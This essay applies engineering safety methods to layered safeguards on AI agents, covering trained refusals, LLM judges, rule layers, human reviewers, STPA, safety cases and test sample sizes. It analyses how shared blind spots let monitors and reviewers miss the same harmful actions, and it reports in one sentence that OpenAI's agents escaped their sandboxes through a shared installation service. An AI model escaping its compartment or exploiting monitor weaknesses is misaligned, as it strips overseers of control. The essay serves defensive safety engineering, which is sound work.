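Nuclear engineers look for shared causes of failure with a cause-defence matrix, which is part of the approach in Mitchell's *A Cause-Defense Approach to the Understanding and Analysis of Common Cause Failures*. The matrix lists possible causes down the side and defences across the top, and each cell rates how much that defence would help against that cause. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's guidelines on modelling common-cause failures, distinguishes defences against the cause from defences against the coupling factor, which is what lets one cause affect several components. If dirty fuel could stop two generators, filtering the fuel defends against the cause, while giving each generator its own tank defends against the coupling.

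Software makes the search more urgent. According to the NRC, engineers could usually assume that a shared failure in older reactor protection systems would come from a slow process such as corrosion, so routine tests might find the first corroded part before the second one failed. Routine tests don't provide that warning for identical programs, which can fail simultaneously, as Johnson notes. The NRC still has separate guidance for reviewing this risk in digital control systems, *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, which it last revised in 2024.

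Suppose a company's AI agent has four layers: trained refusals, an LLM judge from the same vendor, a rule layer and human reviewers. The reviewers see an action only if the judge flags it, and they read the judge's summary instead of the action itself. A small matrix might look like this:

| Shared cause | Layers affected | Use another vendor's judge | Show reviewers the action itself | Test with unpublished cases | Update layers on different days |
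|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's models have the same blind spot | Refusals, judge, reviewers | weak | none | weak | none |
| The judge's summaries play down the danger | Judge, reviewers | weak | strong | weak | none |
| Developers tuned the layers to the same public tests | Refusals, judge, rule layer | weak | none | strong | none |
| One faulty update reaches every automated layer | Refusals, judge, rule layer | weak | none | weak | strong |

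No defence is strong against the blind spot in the first row. It affects the reviewers too, because the judge never sends them the actions it wrongly approves. Only the rule layer is unaffected, so a company that scrapped its rules as outdated would lose its only protection against the blind spot. The company could add another protection by sending reviewers a random sample of the actions the judge approved.

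The matrix takes little more than a few days of staff time, but it covers only the causes that somebody thinks of. Its ratings are also judgements. Tests of mixed panels give some support to the rating for another vendor's judge, but the company would have to test the other ratings itself.

### Keeping layers different

Diversity is the usual defence if a shared cause can't be removed. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with safety-critical software. They have little doubt that adding an independently developed component makes a system more reliable, but say it is very hard to show how much it helps in a particular case. They conclude that diversity probably improves safety a good deal but adds less to confidence that the system is safe. For AI safeguards, a company can at least measure how much its layers overlap by running them all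 on the same cases, which is how Yang found that a rule layer complements a judge.

Layers that differ in design can still share maintenance staff and procedures. At one US plant, a single inadequate procedure kept both emergency generators from starting. An AI company can reduce this risk by having different teams maintain and test each layer, and by updating one layer at a time and watching the results before moving to the next. Urgent fixes, however, then take longer to reach every layer.

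Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in how people work could also gradually erode the independence between layers. For example, reviewers in a hurry might start looking at the judge's verdict before reading the case. The company would nominally still have two layers, but the second would increasingly repeat the first.

### Limiting the spread

No search will find every failure in advance, so it also matters how far a failure can spread. At Champlain Towers South, a wall and a weak point in the floor slabs kept the western part of the tower from falling with the rest. Designers can deliberately divide a structure into compartments with such breaks, but parts on opposite sides of a break can't help carry each other's load.

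For AI agents, the compartments are separate sandboxes, accounts and passwords. Any remaining shared connection can weaken this separation. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through a shared installation service.

Computing services limit the spread of overload in two main ways. In load shedding, a server near its limit turns away some requests so that it can finish the others. Google suggests dropping the least important requests first. With a circuit breaker, the client stops sending requests for a while after several have failed, then tries a few to see whether the service has recovered.

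Limiting retries can help as much as buying servers. In the earlier example of a retry storm, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second was certain to be stable only below 333. Suppose the clients instead limit retries to 10% of their original requests. The limit becomes

1,000 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 909 requests a second

The service's normal load of 900 is now just within the limit. The drawback is that some requests will fail when another attempt would have worked.

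Protections against overload can fail too. Google warns that code that rarely runs often doesn't work when needed, and recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload to check it. Complicated load shedding may also start when it isn't needed or set off a feedback loop. Keeping its settings in one central store lets engineers change them quickly, but also creates a shared dependency that could make every server fail at the same time.

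### Whether to stop when a safeguard fails

A web server can safely reduce its load by turning requests away. An overloaded filter can also let requests through unchecked, but only refusing them preserves the protection. The same choice arises when a safeguard breaks down completely.

Suppose an agent system takes 40,000 actions an hour, one in 1,000 is harmful, and an LLM judge normally stops 90% of the harmful ones. If the judge fails for an hour and the agents keep running, 36 more harmful actions get past this check, and the other layers may miss many of them. Stopping the agents for that hour prevents those 36 but delays almost 40,000 harmless actions.

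Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designing systems so that, if an error can't be contained, they fail into a safe state or the least harmful one available, and then recover. Stopping is usually safe for a coding agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, but it can be expensive, as Cloudflare found. A compromise is to let agents go on reading files and running calculations while holding back actions they can't undo, such as deletions and payments. This requires the company to have sorted the actions beforehand, using a method that doesn't depend on the judge.

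### Analysing the whole system

Several of these problems arise between components, so checking each component for faults can miss them. For example, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a security test continue despite an alarm, neither the monitoring tool nor the rota had broken down.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version software experiment with John Knight, developed a theory of accidents for cases like this. Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for applying it to hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

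1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions, what they control, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction.

For example, if an engineer can pause a company's agents, analysts in the third stage consider whether the engineer might fail to pause them when they are doing harm, pause them when pausing would itself cause harm, act too late, or let them restart too soon. In the fourth stage, they look for reasons each of these could happen. A pause could come too late because the alarm went to someone off duty, or because the monitor reads the logs only every half-hour, during which an agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 180 actions.

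The best evidence on how much effort STPA takes comes from a Google pilot that Mylius cites. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the system they analysed. According to Google, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a large benefit for little effort if the estimate is right, but the engineers could look back on incidents that had already happened, and Google was judging its own work. Engineers in aviation, carmaking, rail and defence also use STPA widely, which suggests that they find it useful but doesn't show how many accidents it prevents.

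Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI. Mylius mentions earlier studies of narrow AI systems and of the AI development process. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to build a description of a generic company that uses AI coding agents internally. They analysed it with STPA and two related methods, one for studying early designs and one for studying everyday variation in how people work.

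Their analysis of the published documents produced about 50 items. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls, but much less so about who was responsible for them:

- Four tasks had no named owner: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the agents.
- Four controls, including sandboxing, had no named author for the rules they enforce.
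- Someone had the authority to expand a deployment, but the documents named nobody with the authority to shrink it.

The last gap is worrying for a system whose load is growing. But as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have given these jobs to people without saying so publicly, and other analysts could reach different results from the same documents. STPA also gives no probabilities. It can show that a judge and a reviewer rely on the same summary, but not how often both will miss a dangerous action.

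### Writing down the assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from an overall claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. A safety case for the I-35W bridge could have exposed the assumption that its gusset plates were stronger than its beams, because that claim would have needed supporting calculations.

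Bloomfield and Rushby favour a stricter version called Assurance 2.0, in which people also record reasons to doubt each claim. These are called defeaters, and the authors of the case have to refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. Suppose a company claims that its judge and rule layer together miss fewer than one in 10,000 harmful actions. Defeaters might include:

- The test actions were easier than real ones.
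- The people who wrote the rules had seen the test actions.
- The vendor has changed the judge's model since the test.
- An attacker could search for actions that get past both layers.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what people measured from what they want to know. For example, testers might report that they found no action that got past both layers. The conclusion that attackers won't find one is a much stronger claim, and it needs an argument connecting it to that measurement.

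Aviation offers some evidence for this kind of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has been caused by failing to verify that a system met its specification. They trace failures to the safety requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers hadn't addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. But this record reflects the whole engineering process, so it doesn't prove that safety cases prevent accidents. Safety cases are often very long, and a team can use one to justify a decision it has already made. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers.

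### Criticisms of AI assurance

In late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that none of the company or national AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on fixing problems by adjusting the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to a "fox guarding the henhouse".

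They also thought the frameworks drew the boundaries of the system too narrowly. Whether an AI model is safe depends on where people use it and what surrounds it, but the developer of a general-purpose model may know neither. Because nobody understands in detail how such models work, developers have to test them from the outside, which gives very low confidence in their safety. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding the model with "guards", simpler components that engineers can more confidently show to be reliable. A guard works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. It can stop an agent from sending data to an unapproved address, for example, but it can't easily tell whether 1,000 lines of code contain a subtle flaw.

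They describe themselves as outsiders to AI, and companies have published much more since then. But in 2025, Mylius found that the leading companies still described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Their frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, which Mylius argues can't give high assurance that nobody has missed a significant risk.

The companies now describe several layers, but their statements about independence, such as Anthropic's on auto mode and OpenAI's on its new network controls, are mostly about how the layers are designed. Outsiders could judge how independent the layers are only if the companies published each layer's miss rate and the joint miss rate on the same cases. The documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied also don't let outsiders check some of the responsibilities and feedback that keep controls working.

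### How many tests it takes

Measuring a low joint miss rate takes a great many tests. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 harmful cases

with no joint miss. Any joint miss raises the number:

| Joint misses found | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |

Yang's main test had 560 dangerous actions. Even if two layers had never missed the same action, the test would have shown only that their joint miss rate was below about one in 190.

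Good safeguards can fail such a test by chance. If the true joint miss rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no joint misses in 30,000 cases is only 22%. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Testing two layers separately takes far fewer cases than testing them together, but only if we assume that the layers fail independently, which is the assumption in question. Under that assumption, each layer needs a miss rate below only 1%, which takes about 300 cases without a miss to show, instead of 30,000 for the layers together.

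A company can save effort without compromising the test by starting with the layer that takes the least work to test. If a filter misses 5% of the 30,000 dangerous cases, human reviewers need to judge only those 1,500. At five minutes each, that takes 125 hours instead of 2,500. The company would also have to mix in harmless cases, because reviewers who knew that every case was dangerous would be unusually alert.

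The 30,000 cases must also differ from one another and resemble what the system will face. Rewording one attack 30,000 times would mostly test a single case. When the model changes, the old results may no longer apply, so a company that updates its model monthly might never finish a test before the results went out of date. It would probably have to run a smaller test after every change and a full one less often.

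For the most dangerous systems, testing alone can't provide enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a standard of less than one critical failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets it would take, by the rule of three, 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead rely heavily on understanding how the system works, but nobody yet understands large AI models that well.

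### When another layer makes things worse

A search for weaknesses often ends with a proposal to add another layer, but this can overload the existing ones. Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 cases a day and receive 1,500, and the agents take 300,000 harmless actions a day. A new filter that wrongly flags 1% of these would add 3,000 cases, bringing the total to 4,500, more than twice what the reviewers can read. The filter might catch some dangerous actions that nothing else did, but the reviewers would start missing others. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would add 300 cases, and the total of 1,800 would be within the reviewers' limit. The company can do this calculation before installing the filter, just as bridge owners now have to check the plates before adding concrete.

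Each layer also adds new ways to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a fire-suppression system for an aircraft's electronics, which reduces one hazard but creates another if it malfunctions. They argue that such protections should loosen the connections between parts of a system rather than add new ones. A monitor that can only read logs is safer in this respect than one that can also change the agent's instructions.

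These objections are a reason to sometimes replace a layer instead of adding another. A company with three similar judges could swap one for a different kind of check without having more layers to maintain.

Diversity can be cheap, since a rule layer like Yang's is only a list of text patterns. Where it costs more, as when a complex system has to be built twice, a company could reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. Planning for diversity early is probably also cheaper than adding it later. FHWA notes that strengthening an inadequate gusset plate on an existing bridge costs more than making the plate thicker in the design, and a company that has built its agent, filter and judge around one vendor's model may find it similarly expensive to separate them.
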